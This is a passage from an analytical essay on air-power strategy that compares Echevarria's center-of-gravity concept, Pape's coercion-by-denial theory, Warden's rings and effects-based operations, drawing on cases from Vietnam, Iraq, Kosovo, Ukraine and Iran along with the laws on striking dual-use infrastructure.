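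Echevarria would also teach planners when to stop looking for a center of gravity. He thinks the search is unnecessary if the attacker does not need to leave the enemy defenseless, and usually fruitless if the enemy is too fragmented for a blow to one part to affect the rest. He warns that an enemy may still strike back after a fatal blow, as a spider's legs keep moving after it dies. These limits make the concept more believable, but they mean it applies in far fewer cases than the doctrine suggests.

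### Found by study or supplied by a template

The main disagreement is whether planners must study a particular enemy to find its center of gravity or can locate it with a general template. Clausewitz's list in Book Eight is a modest template that sorts enemies into types and suggests a likely center for each, but his comments on Paris and Vienna show that he still expected planners to study the case. Strange's chain gives planners a series of questions. Warden's rings go further and provide a default answer, the leadership, before anyone has studied the country.

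A template gives a staff a starting point and makes it harder to forget a whole part of the enemy, so it is useful even if its first answer is sometimes wrong. It becomes misleading when it leaves out the deciding facts, such as the attacker's own weaknesses or a quarrel between two allies. Researchers could measure how often this happens by giving several teams the same information about an enemy before a war. Some teams would use a template while others studied the country's politics and history, and each would name a center and predict the effects of attacking it. In 2012 Echevarria complained that nobody had tested the theory systematically, and that scholars had mostly asked whether commanders applied it correctly.

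The war in Ukraine suggests how such a test might turn out. Echevarria found that different analysts had identified Russia's center of gravity as Vladimir Putin, the armed forces, Putin's tacit bargain with the Russian people, Ukraine's major cities and the Black Sea coast. He himself chooses Putin, because Putin started the war, has the power to stop it and has no obvious rival for control of the military.

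Echevarria thinks Ukraine's center of gravity changed during the war. In February 2022 it was President Volodymyr Zelensky, whose decision to stay in Kyiv rallied the country and helped bring in foreign support. Within months it was that support, and Echevarria thinks another leader would now take Zelensky's place if he died. A template that put leaders first would therefore have been right about Ukraine only at the start of the war.

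The same template would have led to Echevarria's conclusion that Putin is Russia's center of gravity, but it could still have produced a poor plan. Echevarria doubts that killing Putin would end the war, since a successor could continue it. This fits poorly with his older definition, under which a blow to the center should bring down the whole system. He had also reserved the concept for wars of complete defeat, yet he applies it to a war in which Ukraine is trying to make Russia stop. He advises making the war unwinnable for Russia, so that continuing it threatens Putin's hold on power. That would put pressure on Putin by defeating his army's plans.

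## The case that states yield only when their forces cannot win

The advice to make Russia's war unwinnable resembles a theory by Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Pape thinks a government gives in when it stops believing that its military plan can succeed. He argues that bombing its cities, economy or leaders rarely destroys that belief, so an attacker should usually concentrate on the enemy's army, Warden's outermost ring.

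Pape began by asking why the United States had lost in Vietnam to a much weaker country. According to Parton's *Historic Book Review Bombing to Win*, Pape strengthened his book by discussing it with staff and students at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama, including Warden.

### What a leader weighs

In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) defines coercion as an effort to change a state's behavior by manipulating costs and benefits. The state still has to decide to give in, which separates coercion from conquest. Coercion also differs from deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting at all. Pape considers coercion harder than deterrence because the target usually has to surrender something it already holds and values more than the attacker does.

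Parton explains the formula behind the theory:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of resisting. B is what the state gains if resistance succeeds, and p(B) is the chance that it will. C is what the state may lose by resisting, and p(C) is the chance of that loss. The state should give in when R falls below zero.

Pape compares four strategies, three of which act on a term in the formula.

| Strategy | What the attacker does | Intended effect |
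|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Makes civilians suffer | Raises C |
| Risk | Does limited damage and threatens more | Raises p(C) |
| Denial | Wrecks the enemy's military plan | Lowers p(B) |
| Decapitation | Kills leaders or cuts their communications | Removes or paralyzes whoever decides |

Suppose a government values a province at 100 and sees a 60 percent chance of keeping it and an 80 percent chance of suffering damage worth 50. R = 100 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.8 = 20, so it fights on. Making the damage certain lowers R only to 10. If the chance of damage stays at 80 percent, the attacker has to raise the damage from 50 to more than 75 to bring R below zero by punishment alone. Denial works at the original level of damage if it cuts the government's chance of keeping the province below 40 percent.

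The formula does not favor denial. If the province were worth 500, an attacker would need to raise the damage above 375 or cut the chance of success below 8 percent, and both are difficult. Pape's preference for denial rests on the empirical claim that conventional bombing seldom hurts a modern state enough to outweigh what it is fighting for. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their territory, governments can ration goods and evacuate cities, and people under bombardment tend to blame the attacker. Denial, by contrast, can defeat even a government that cares deeply about the issue, because a prize it has no chance of winning adds nothing to R.

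The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued the opposite in 1921. Schmitt (2006), in *Effects-Based Operations and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, quotes his argument that civilians were least able to endure attack, so bombing them would end wars quickly and might save lives overall. That is a serious moral argument if bombing civilians does end wars quickly, but Pape found that it rarely does. In a passage Parton quotes, Pape also reported that of the thousands of planning documents he had read, none contained more than a page explaining how destroying a target would produce the desired political change.

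### Two bombing campaigns in Vietnam

Pape's neatest comparison is from Vietnam. The United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South, and failed. In 1972, a similar set of campaigns helped bring the North to the negotiating table and halted its operations against the South for several years. Pape calls this a modest success in the 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil*.

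Pape uses the contrast to test other explanations. American determination had, if anything, declined by 1972, and neither side's interests in South Vietnam had changed in a way that would explain the result. The bombing hit nearly the same military targets in both periods and killed fewer civilians in the second. The North's strategy, however, had changed from guerrilla warfare to a massive conventional invasion, which American aircraft and the South Vietnamese army could stop together.

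The comparison is persuasive evidence against punishment, since the campaign that hurt civilians less achieved more. It is weaker evidence for denial, because the United States had also lowered its demands. The peace agreement of January 1973 let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. A government that has to give up less has less reason to resist, so the smaller demands may explain part of the success.

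### Counting successes and failures

Pape applied the theory to strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War and studied Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq in depth. He now counts 40 cases, while Parton counts 33. Pape concluded that when coercion worked, denial was usually the reason, that punishment rarely if ever worked, and that decapitation rarely won concessions without help from other methods. He attributes Japan's surrender mainly to its inability to stop an invasion, rather than to the destruction of its cities.

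Pape counts a case as a success only if the target gives in well before complete defeat. He counts Germany in 1945 as a failure because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin. Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, point out that bombing had still made that fight much easier. Pape's rule makes sense for a study of coercion, but a planner can't use the results to decide which bombing would help most in a war that the army will have to finish.

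Parton also criticizes the study for giving equal weight to Japan's eight-year war in China and Germany's four-day campaign against the Netherlands. Parton adds that social scientists often test a theory on the same cases they used to build it, which makes a good fit weaker evidence for the theory.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001) partly answer this second criticism in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, which examines all the attempts they could identify to coerce a state with air power between 1917 and 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their totals of 19 successes and 34 failures, a success rate of 36 percent. They used probit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. They hypothesized that attackers do better by exploiting military weaknesses than civilian ones, that the target's type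 of government matters, and that demanding a change of leadership makes success less likely.

The result supported Pape's central point, since military vulnerability made success more likely and civilian vulnerability made no difference. But 53 cases are few for a test with several factors, and Pape had used many of them himself. Researchers who already know that a country gave in may also be quicker to judge that its army was vulnerable. The study weakens the case for punishment as a general method, but it cannot show whether punishment worked in a particular case.

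### The exchange with Warden and Watts

Warden and Barry Watts, a defense analyst and former Air Force officer, criticized the book in the journal *Security Studies* in 1997. Venable and Lukasik summarize their main objections. Warden thought Pape had undervalued decapitation and focused too much on the enemy's army, although many conflicts are about more than control of territory. Watts thought Pape treated cause and effect in war as too predictable and neglected chance, uncertainty and friction, Clausewitz's word for the many small difficulties that upset plans.

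Pape responded by pointing to Iraq. brucemillerca's blog post *Decapitation strikes* quotes his verdict that Warden's strategy was carried out in the opening days of the 1991 war and "failed completely". Pape accepted that air power made Iraq withdraw from Kuwait, but he credited the attacks on Iraq's army, which left it unable to resist a ground offensive.

Warden's point about territory remains valid. *Warden Vs Pape* (Bence, 2000) lists three limits that Pape concedes. Denial wins concessions only over territory the enemy can no longer hold, the attacker has to keep up the pressure until there is a settlement, and the method is expensive because ground forces must occupy the disputed land. Pape also expected guerrillas to be largely immune. His theory therefore has less to offer an attacker who wants a government to give up a weapons program or stop funding a militia.

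Watts's criticism is fair, but it weakens Warden's case more than Pape's. Warden's belief in certainty leaves no room for chance, while Pape claims only that some strategies succeed more often than others.

Pape was right that the opening strikes did not bring Iraq to terms. But they did not fail completely, because they also disabled the air defenses that would have protected the Iraqi army from the attacks Pape considers decisive. Bence argues that the two theories belong together, since the coalition applied both and won. But he also writes that the strategic attacks had paralyzed Iraq's leaders while their troops showed no sign of retreating. If so, paralyzing the leaders did not get the coalition what it wanted, and the attacks on the army achieved most of what remained.

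Critics make a stronger case against Pape's categories. Venable and Lukasik note that military leaders are part of the armed forces, so bombing a headquarters could count as decapitation or denial. Denial can also include attacks on the factories that equip an army. If every attack that weakens an army counts as denial, it is much easier to show that denial works.

### The hammer and the anvil

Pape advises using aircraft and ground troops together, like a hammer and an anvil. Aircraft can destroy enemy soldiers who gather to hold a line against the ground force, and if the soldiers scatter to escape the aircraft, the ground force can defeat them one group at a time. He thinks precision weapons made the most difference in attacks on enemy forces, because air forces could always wreck a city with enough ordinary bombs but could rarely hit a tank or truck.

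By his figures, six weeks of air attack on the Iraqi army in 1991 killed more than 30,000 soldiers, led another 100,000 to desert and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment behind the front. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO aircraft struck the Bosnian Serb army's command posts, units and supply bridges while about 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops attacked that army, which was half their size. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, agreed to negotiate although no bomb had fallen on Belgrade, his capital.

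Pape adds Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, where attempts to kill or frighten the leaders failed but later attacks on their armies succeeded. In Afghanistan, the Taliban's front lines collapsed within days once aircraft began supporting local troops. Both cases illustrate the hammer and anvil well, but under the rule Pape applied to Germany, neither counts as successful coercion because the attackers overthrew both governments.

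The method also works only against an enemy with an army worth attacking. Venable and Lukasik argue that potential opponents have studied the 1991 war and learned to hide, scatter and deceive. These tactics may protect their soldiers from aircraft, but they also make it harder to hold ground. An opponent who does not need to hold ground, such as one firing missiles from hidden launchers, avoids much of this dilemma.

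### Power cuts in Iraq, Serbia and Ukraine

Electricity is the standard example of an organic essential. Pape writes that advocates of strategic bombing won approval in August 1990 for strikes on Iraqi power plants partly because American officials had forgotten that similar campaigns failed in Korea and Vietnam.

One reason such campaigns disappoint is that a government can decide who loses electricity first. Suppose a country produces 100 units of electricity. Its armed forces and arms factories use 15, its hospitals and water systems use 25, and everyone else uses 60. If the government supplies them in that order, attacks must cut output by more than 85 units before the armed forces and arms factories lose any electricity.

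| Electricity left | Military | Hospitals and water | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| 50 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If a government could direct electricity wherever it chose and put the military first, the military would lose nothing until the country had lost more than 85 percent of its supply, by which time hospitals and water systems would have none. A real grid is less flexible, because damage in one place can cut off a base or a radar whatever the government prefers, but armies also have generators. An attack on electricity therefore tends to punish civilians long before it denies the army anything, unless it disables something the army needs at a particular moment.

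In 1991, according to Venable and Lukasik, the coalition's planners wanted to cut Iraq's power mainly to weaken air defenses and communications, though they did not object to the effects on civilians. By mid-February Baghdad had no electricity, but the Iraqi army was still in Kuwait and the government had not accepted the coalition's terms. The power cuts may have helped aircraft reach their targets, but they did not by themselves change the government's policy.

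Serbia in 1999 is harder to explain with Pape's argument. NATO wanted Milosevic to stop driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo and to withdraw his forces, but it had no army fighting there. Its attacks on Serbian forces in Kosovo did little to stop the expulsions, which sped up after the bombing began. Venable and Lukasik write that Milosevic moved toward a deal only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia, and that he had come to believe it was willing to destroy the country's infrastructure.

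Pape accepts that Kosovo is the one case in a century where punishing civilians may have worked, but he thinks fear of invasion is the likelier explanation. The bombing killed about 500 Serbian civilians, few by historical standards, and attacks on new strategic targets were declining, while NATO was widening roads in Albania and had more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. He also cites the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who met Milosevic on 8 June and told reporters that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace plan failed. But Milosevic had already accepted the peace plan on 3 June, so the remark is better evidence for why he kept to the agreement than for why he made it.

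Byman and Waxman (2000) argue in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* that bombing did not bring Serbia to terms alone, but worked together with the Kosovo Liberation Army (an Albanian guerrilla force), the threat of invasion and Russia's declining support for Serbia. This explanation fits the timing best, since several of these pressures were growing at once. It also means that nobody can use Kosovo to measure what the damage to Serbia's power supply achieved.

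Russia began large-scale strikes on Ukraine's power system in October 2022 and has repeatedly resumed them. Ukrainians have lived through long blackouts, some in freezing weather. Their government did not accept Russia's terms, and their army was still fighting more than three years later. Unlike Serbia, Ukraine was losing electricity while a large army was attacking it, and it still refused to yield. That fits Pape's theory, because the Ukrainian army could still hold most of the front. It also fits the simpler explanation that Ukrainians were fighting for their country's survival and considered surrender worse than the blackouts.

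### Transport and civilians

The evidence for attacking transport is better, because a large army cannot easily do without it. Venable and Lukasik cite the economic historian Adam Tooze, who found that attacks on Germany's economy and transport system after September 1944 had "devastating" and "immediate" effects on its war effort. They also cite the historian Phillips O'Brien, who argues that bombing deep inside Germany limited its army's ability to move. These attacks hit Warden's second and third rings, but they worked as what Pape calls denial, since they made the German army easier to defeat but did not make the government give in.

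Felker (1998) argues in *Airpower, Chaos, and Infrastructure* that the debate over targeting leaders or armies had caused airmen to neglect infrastructure. In his main example, from the Cold War, NATO planners in Germany had dismissed the Warsaw Pact's fuel system as a target because destroying it would take several thousand flights. In the mid-1980s, Checkmate asked instead what fuel a Soviet breakthrough in northern Germany would need. It found ten critical supply points and estimated that about 150 flights could disrupt them. Nobody tested the estimate, but the much lower number came from studying the enemy's plan before choosing targets, as Pape recommends.

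Felker adds that farming societies are hard to coerce from the air because they have few developed networks to disrupt. More connected societies offer more targets but may also have more ways to work around the damage, so dependence on infrastructure does not by itself show how easily an attacker can stop a country.

Warden did not want to attack civilians directly, and the record supports him. The heavier civilian toll in North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 won no concession. In 2026, American and Israeli forces killed more than 3,000 civilians in Iran, according to the Stimson Center, a research organization in Washington. President Donald Trump had called for Iran's unconditional surrender, but Iran refused, and he sought a ceasefire instead of sending in ground troops.

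The same commentary concludes that every American attempt to win a war by bombing has failed. That goes too far, since NATO got most of what it wanted in Kosovo without a ground invasion. The commentary also treats all of Trump's aims alike. An attacker can sink a navy without coercing its owner, but making Iran stop supporting armed groups requires its government to change its policy, and surrender requires it to consent to almost everything. Pape's theory would predict failure on those last two aims, because no invading army threatened to take what Iran was defending.

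### Dual-use systems in law

The law of war has no separate category for dual-use systems, such as a power grid that serves both a radar network and a hospital. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lets attackers strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Even then, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The protocol also forbids attacks whose main purpose is to terrorize civilians.

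The United States has not joined the protocol. Schmitt explains that its rules still bind states outside it where they reflect customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as an obligation. The American military reads the first test more broadly than many other countries do, to include objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as an industry whose exports pay for the war.

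Whether an attack offers a military advantage therefore depends partly on its purpose. Cutting power to stop a radar from guiding missiles can offer one, at least if the radar has no generator, but cutting it to make a population miserable does not. Warden's aim of putting pressure on a leader is harder to justify than denial, because a political concession is not in itself a military advantage.

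Lawyers also disagree about how much indirect harm to count. A blackout may kill nobody on the first night but stop water treatment and cause disease weeks later. An attack on a power station may therefore look almost harmless if planners count only the people nearby, but may be unlawful if they count everyone who depends on the grid.

In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military and defense officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had targeted civilian objects. They added that even where an installation might have been a lawful target, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. These are warrant-stage findings, not convictions, but they show that some military use of a grid does not make every attack on it lawful.

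### What is fragile about a state

Warden thought states were fragile because they depended on a few hundred targets. He was largely right about services such as electricity, but wrong to expect a government's resistance to be equally fragile. A government can pass much of the hardship on to its people while it keeps its army supplied, and its people may accept that if they think the alternative is worse.

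The inner rings can still contain good targets if the planner first asks what the enemy's military plan requires. Cutting off the fuel for Patton's offensive, Warden's example of paralysis, is an equally good example of denial.

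## The case that an enemy's reactions cannot be planned

A planner who has worked out what an enemy's military plan requires still has to guess how the enemy will react to losing it. Effects-based operations (EBO), the approach David Deptula used to choose targets in 1991, built plans around that guess. EBO starts from the behavior the attacker wants and works back to the actions expected to cause it. The US military tried to plan whole campaigns this way in the early 2000s, but the command that led the effort abandoned it in 2008.

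### From choosing targets to planning campaigns

Gregor writes in *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations* that U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed methods for all the services, extended effects-based operations (EBO) from choosing targets to general planning, which also covered diplomacy, information and economic pressure.

This took far more knowledge of the enemy, and planners relied on two methods to get it. In system-of-systems analysis, researchers divided an adversary into political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure systems, then looked for the nodes through which an attacker could influence the rest. In operational net assessment, they gathered the results into a database of nodes and links that planners could consult.

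Suppose a country arms a militia across its border and an attacker wants the support to stop. The attacker's planner starts with the desired effect: the government ends its support. Analysts look for a node that affects this support and find that most of the weapons cross one railway bridge. The planner chooses an action, destroying the bridge, and a resource, such as two aircraft with precision bombs.

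The planner also chooses measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance shows whether the attackers did what they intended, here whether the bridge fell. A measure of effectiveness shows whether this had the intended result, such as fewer weapons reaching the militia and, eventually, a change in the government's policy. Planners using EBO therefore had to write down how damage would lead to political change, a step Pape had found almost entirely missing from older plans.

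### How the odds multiply

The bridge plan works only if five things happen in turn. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance.

| Step | Chance that everything has worked so far |
|---|---|
| The aircraft destroy the bridge | 80% |
| Weapons shipments fall sharply | 64% |
| The militia runs short of ammunition | 51% |
| The militia stops attacking | 41% |
| The government decides that its support is pointless and ends it | 33% |

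The last figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33. Each step is likely to succeed, but the whole plan fails about two times in three. For the plan to have an 80 percent chance of success, each step would need a chance of about 96 percent.

The probabilities multiply like this only if the steps are independent. If all five depend on whether the planner has understood the enemy correctly, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the plan could work as often as 80 percent of the time. If success at one step provokes the enemy into blocking the next, the plan could work much less than 33 percent of the time.

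An advocate of EBO can reply that an attacker should pursue several chains at once. If two independent chains each have a 33 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.55, or 55 percent. With three chains it is about 70 percent. This is a good argument for parallel attack, but all the chains in this example end with a decision by the same government. If there is only an 80 percent chance that it will decide as the attacker hopes, no number of chains can raise the overall chance of success above 80 percent.

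### Friction, interaction and chance

Critics doubted that anyone could know those percentages. Many drew on Clausewitz, and the historian Alan Beyerchen had already worked out the argument in detail. *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (Beyerchen, 1992) starts with two of Clausewitz's ideas, friction and interaction. Friction means that a single soldier can delay a column or garble a message, and nobody can calculate in advance which small failure will matter. To explain interaction, Clausewitz compared war to a wrestling match, in which the two bodies take positions that neither wrestler could hold alone. He wrote that "the very nature of interaction is bound to make it unpredictable."

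Beyerchen connects this to the mathematics of nonlinear systems. A linear system must be proportional, meaning that twice the cause produces twice the result, and additive, meaning that two causes together produce the sum of what each would produce alone. Additivity lets an analyst break a problem into pieces, solve each one and add up the answers.

The bridge plan could violate both conditions. A first raid might frighten the government into talks, and a second might make it angry enough to send troops. The militia might also cope easily with losing either the railway or the main road, but collapse if it lost both. This is Barlow's point about substitutes.

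Some nonlinear systems also magnify tiny differences in where they start. One example is a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Starting values of 0.400 and 0.401 give results that are still close after three rounds, at 0.520 and 0.512, but after ten rounds the results are 0.298 and 0.997. Even though the rule is completely known, an error of one part in 400 at the start makes the ten-round forecast useless.

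Clausewitz said that a theory of war should hover between passion, chance and policy like an object suspended between three magnets. Beyerchen points out that a real pendulum released over three magnets swings so irregularly that nobody can make it repeat its path, even though the pendulum, unlike war, follows fixed rules in the form of Newton's laws.

Beyerchen also borrows three kinds of chance from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. The first comes from many small causes that average out, so a planner can use statistics to estimate, for example, how many bombs will miss. The second comes from one tiny cause that the system magnifies, such as a quarrel between a minister and a militia commander. The third comes from treating parts of the world as separate when they affect each other, as when analysts study a country's railways and overlook its coming election. A probability estimate of 80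 percent means much less in the last two cases, because the planner has no long record of similar events to base it on.

Beyerchen relies mostly on a close reading of *On War*, which shows that the argument is coherent more than it shows how unpredictable actual wars are. He also allows for some prediction. An observer can anticipate the general pattern of the pendulum's motion, and Clausewitz thought that small demands usually meet less resistance than large ones, at least when the public on both sides is calm. The argument is a strong objection to exact forecasts many steps ahead, but a much weaker one to rough forecasts one or two steps ahead.

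### An enemy that plans its own changes

Unlike a physical system, an enemy can find out what its attacker expects and do something else. In Schneider and Grinter's book, Szafranski advised a state that expected a parallel attack to plan its changes before the war, because planned changes work better than random ones. It could turn its military hierarchy into a network and make weapons in civilian factories. Once attacked, it might withdraw its uniformed troops and send special forces or terrorists to the attacker's homeland. Szafranski admitted that some of these measures would be illegal. If an enemy followed his advice, the attacker's database would describe a system the enemy had already decided to abandon.

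Germany adapted with less preparation. Allied analysts chose ball bearings as a target because tanks, aircraft and vehicles needed them, and bombers heavily damaged the Schweinfurt factories that made most of the bearings. But German manufacturers had stockpiles, could buy bearings abroad and redesigned machines to use fewer, so production never collapsed, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026). The analysts were right about what German industry needed and how to damage it, but wrong about how it would respond.

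### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command tested its new methods in a large exercise called Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002. The American side planned a rapid campaign against a state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded that state's forces. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which left little for American electronic surveillance to intercept. When he concluded that an attack was coming, he struck first. In the simulation, his missiles and small boats sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

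The organizers refloated the fleet and continued, and later restricted what Van Riper's forces could do. He gave up his command in protest and complained that the organizers had scripted the result. They replied that they could not cancel the remaining live training for thousands of troops because of one bad day.

Restarting a war game is reasonable, and a surprise attack might have sunk the fleet no matter how its staff had planned. The sinking still shows that a detailed picture of an enemy may not reveal its next move. The organizers' restrictions on the enemy's choices did more damage to the case for EBO, because an American victory could no longer show that the method worked against an enemy who was free to react.

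Van Riper became one of EBO's fiercest critics. According to Gregor, he considered operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis pseudoscience and compared them to the numerical methods that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara imposed on the military during the Vietnam War.

### Lebanon and Mattis's order

General James Mattis, a Marine who led Joint Forces Command, ended its work on effects-based operations (EBO) in August 2008. His main example was Israel's war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in summer 2006. His *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* cites assessments that blamed Israel's poor performance partly on its reliance on EBO. A US Army study found that some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical military systems could completely immobilize an enemy, leaving little or no need for ground troops. Hezbollah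 kept firing rockets into Israel until the ceasefire.

Mattis also quotes a complaint that thousands of officers could not understand the new terminology. That is weaker evidence against EBO, because Israel had developed another elaborate planning method, Systemic Operational Design, which Gregor notes the US Army promoted as an alternative to EBO. Mattis himself accepts that Israel's failure had several causes. The belief that air attacks could immobilize Hezbollah is stronger evidence against EBO, since it closely resembles Warden's idea of paralysis.

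Mattis ordered his command to stop using, sponsoring or exporting EBO and its two supporting methods. He listed nine objections that the Army, the Marine Corps and others had raised, several of which concern the enemy. These critics said that EBO requires predictability and knowledge that nobody can attain, cannot predict how leaders and societies will react, and neglects passion, imagination and willpower.

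Most of the other objections concern the attacker's own headquarters. They are that EBO was too prescriptive and hard to understand, put staffs in charge instead of commanders, encouraged micromanagement and failed to give subordinates clear, timely orders. These problems would matter even if the forecasts were fairly good. A headquarters that keeps asking for more information slows its own decisions, which is what Boyd hoped to do to an enemy. Mattis wanted commanders to explain their purpose and leave the method to subordinates, who could adjust as the enemy reacted.

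Some of his evidence is less convincing. He writes that precision strikes alone proved ineffective in Iraq in 1991, in Kosovo in 1999 and in the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kosovo is a poor example, since NATO largely achieved its aims there.

### Where prediction works

Mattis accepted, however, that effects-based thinking can help planners choose targets in well-defined "closed systems" such as power grids, road networks and railways, where analysts can measure the effects. An engineer can learn how much traffic a bridge carries and whether trains have another route, but analysts have no comparable measurement for predicting when a government will abandon an ally.

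In the bridge plan, the first two steps are mostly engineering, and the last three depend increasingly on what people decide. If excellent research made the first two steps certain, the plan's chance of success would rise from 33 percent to 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Further study of the railway could not raise it higher. Planners can therefore use the distinction to decide where to stop collecting data as well as which forecasts to trust.

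Even a power grid behaves as a closed system only for a short time. Its equipment follows physical laws, but its operators can reroute electricity, make repairs or, like some Iraqi managers in 1991, switch off undamaged plants to protect them. An attacker can predict how a grid will behave over the next minute much better than how its owners will have changed it a month later.

### The defense of EBO

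Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer who had taught doctrine, argued in *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009) that Joint Forces Command had spoiled a sound idea by bundling EBO with operational net assessment, which was supposed to provide almost perfect awareness, and with a simplified systems analysis that was also supposed to allow prediction. The Air Force objected strenuously, but mostly inside doctrine offices and universities. Anticipating outcomes "can never be a perfect science" in a world of complex systems, according to Air Force doctrine that he quotes.

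The quotations support Hukill on what the doctrine promised. But by his own account, EBO had been developing for 15 years, and neither Air Force nor joint doctrine explained it well until 2004 and 2006. In the meantime, organizations made up their own versions, and the one from Joint Forces Command reached commanders in the field. Little in Hukill's version is new, either. He advises planners to start with the outcome they want, consider every means of reaching it, expect surprises and check their progress. This advice is hard to object to, but it is also hard to test if its defenders attribute every failure to misuse.

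Other airmen said experience had already proved EBO right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* (2008) reports their example from 1991, when attacks on Iraq's electricity shut down its air defenses with much less effort than destroying every radar and missile battery would have taken. The system in that example is close to the kind Mattis exempted, so it does little to answer him. Their argument about the 2003 invasion of Iraq is better. They said General Tommy Franks, who commanded it, had planned only for the main combat, and that starting from the desired outcome would have made planners consider what came next, which planners can do without being able to predict it.

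Gregor, who taught social science at the US Army's staff college, thinks the critics made their task too easy by holding EBO to the standards of physics. Poverty does not always lead to civil war, but researchers can still collect cases, look for patterns and become more confident about what usually happens. He admits that early system-of-systems analyses were often just collections of facts, because nobody had defined the problem they were meant to solve.

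Gregor also asks what would replace measurement. In August 2009, General Stanley McChrystal asked for more troops in Afghanistan, though he wrote in his own assessment that his command still had to develop ways to measure the effects of its strategy. Gregor questions how McChrystal could know that the current strategy was failing or that his own would work. The question also applies to Mattis's approach, because a commander who improvises still needs to find out whether his actions are working. Mattis partly accepted this and kept periodic assessments of progress.

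### Planning for a range of outcomes

Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, suggested a middle position in *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), several years before Mattis's order. He defines EBO as planning that considers direct, indirect and cascading effects, which actions may achieve "with different degrees of probability". He says planners should describe the most likely outcome, a best case and a worst case instead of making one forecast. He suggests setting the best and worst cases at roughly 90 percent limits, which planners would have to judge for themselves.

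Paul Davis's main example is an attempt to stop an invading army from the air. Analysts often assumed that the invaders would keep advancing bravely until they had lost a large share of their vehicles. Davis treats the point at which they give up as uncertain because it depends on their morale and cohesion. He compares a standard plan with one that concentrates on the leading units. The distances below are invented, but they follow the pattern he found.

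| Plan | Advance in the best case | Most likely advance | Advance in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard air strikes | 150 km | 200 km | 250 km |
| Strikes on the leading units | 50 km | 180 km | 260 km |

Concentrating on the leading units may work far better than the standard plan and is unlikely to work much worse, so the commander can choose it without knowing which outcome will happen.

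The range matters more if the commander also considers placing a small ground force in the army's path, 200 kilometers from the border. A commander who relied on a single forecast of 180 kilometers would think these troops safe, but in the worst case the invaders might overrun them. Paul Davis concludes that a commander might accept this risk in some circumstances, but would otherwise have to keep the troops out or reduce the risk, perhaps by moving the defense line back.

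This approach answers much of the critics' case while still using analysis. But planners choose the limits by judgment and cannot include a reaction that nobody has thought of. Leaders can also ignore the worst case. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Just Security reports that American military leaders had anticipated the closure but political leaders had rejected the possibility.

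### What survives in Air Force doctrine

The Air Force kept an "effects-based approach to operations" in its doctrine long after Mattis's order. On 4 August 2025, the LeMay Center, which writes that doctrine, released a new edition of its publication on strategic attack. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-02, Strategic Attack* explains that the new edition replaces the approach with effects-based and objectives-based principles of targeting. EBO is thus again used roughly as it was in 1991, to help planners choose targets.

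The US *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-02, Strategic Attack* still tells planners to reason from the objective to the effect, the target and then the means, but it concedes a great deal to the critics. It compares adversary systems to living organisms, says that indirect effects are often unpredictable and warns planners against assuming that an enemy will not react, with Schweinfurt as the main example. It recommends thorough war games but adds that no method is foolproof.

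But the same publication also says that very small disturbances can sometimes cascade and change a whole system, and that finding the right ones is "at the heart" of strategic attack. This fits poorly with its warnings, because if a small attack can have an enormous effect, so can a small error in the attacker's picture of the enemy.

The disproportion between an attack and its effect can also work against the attacker, as it did in the Strait of Hormuz. Just Security reports that American strikes destroyed a substantial part of the mines, small boats and missiles that Iran used to threaten ships there. In August 2026, five months into the campaign, commercial traffic was still severely limited, because a credible threat from the remaining weapons was enough to keep ships away.

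## Whether removing leaders paralyzes a state

Iran kept up its threat to shipping after losing its supreme leader and many of its senior commanders in an attack on the first day of the war. The attack is the clearest recent test of Warden's claim that a whole system depends on its leadership.

### Three results that people confuse

People who say that removing a leader works may mean any of three things. Coordination may pause, so that orders stop arriving and units act alone or not at all. Of the three outcomes, only this one can amount to strategic paralysis, and only if the pause is deep and lasting. Policy may change because a successor grants what the old leader refused. Or the regime may collapse, so that the institutions that choose leaders and command the security forces lose control of the country.

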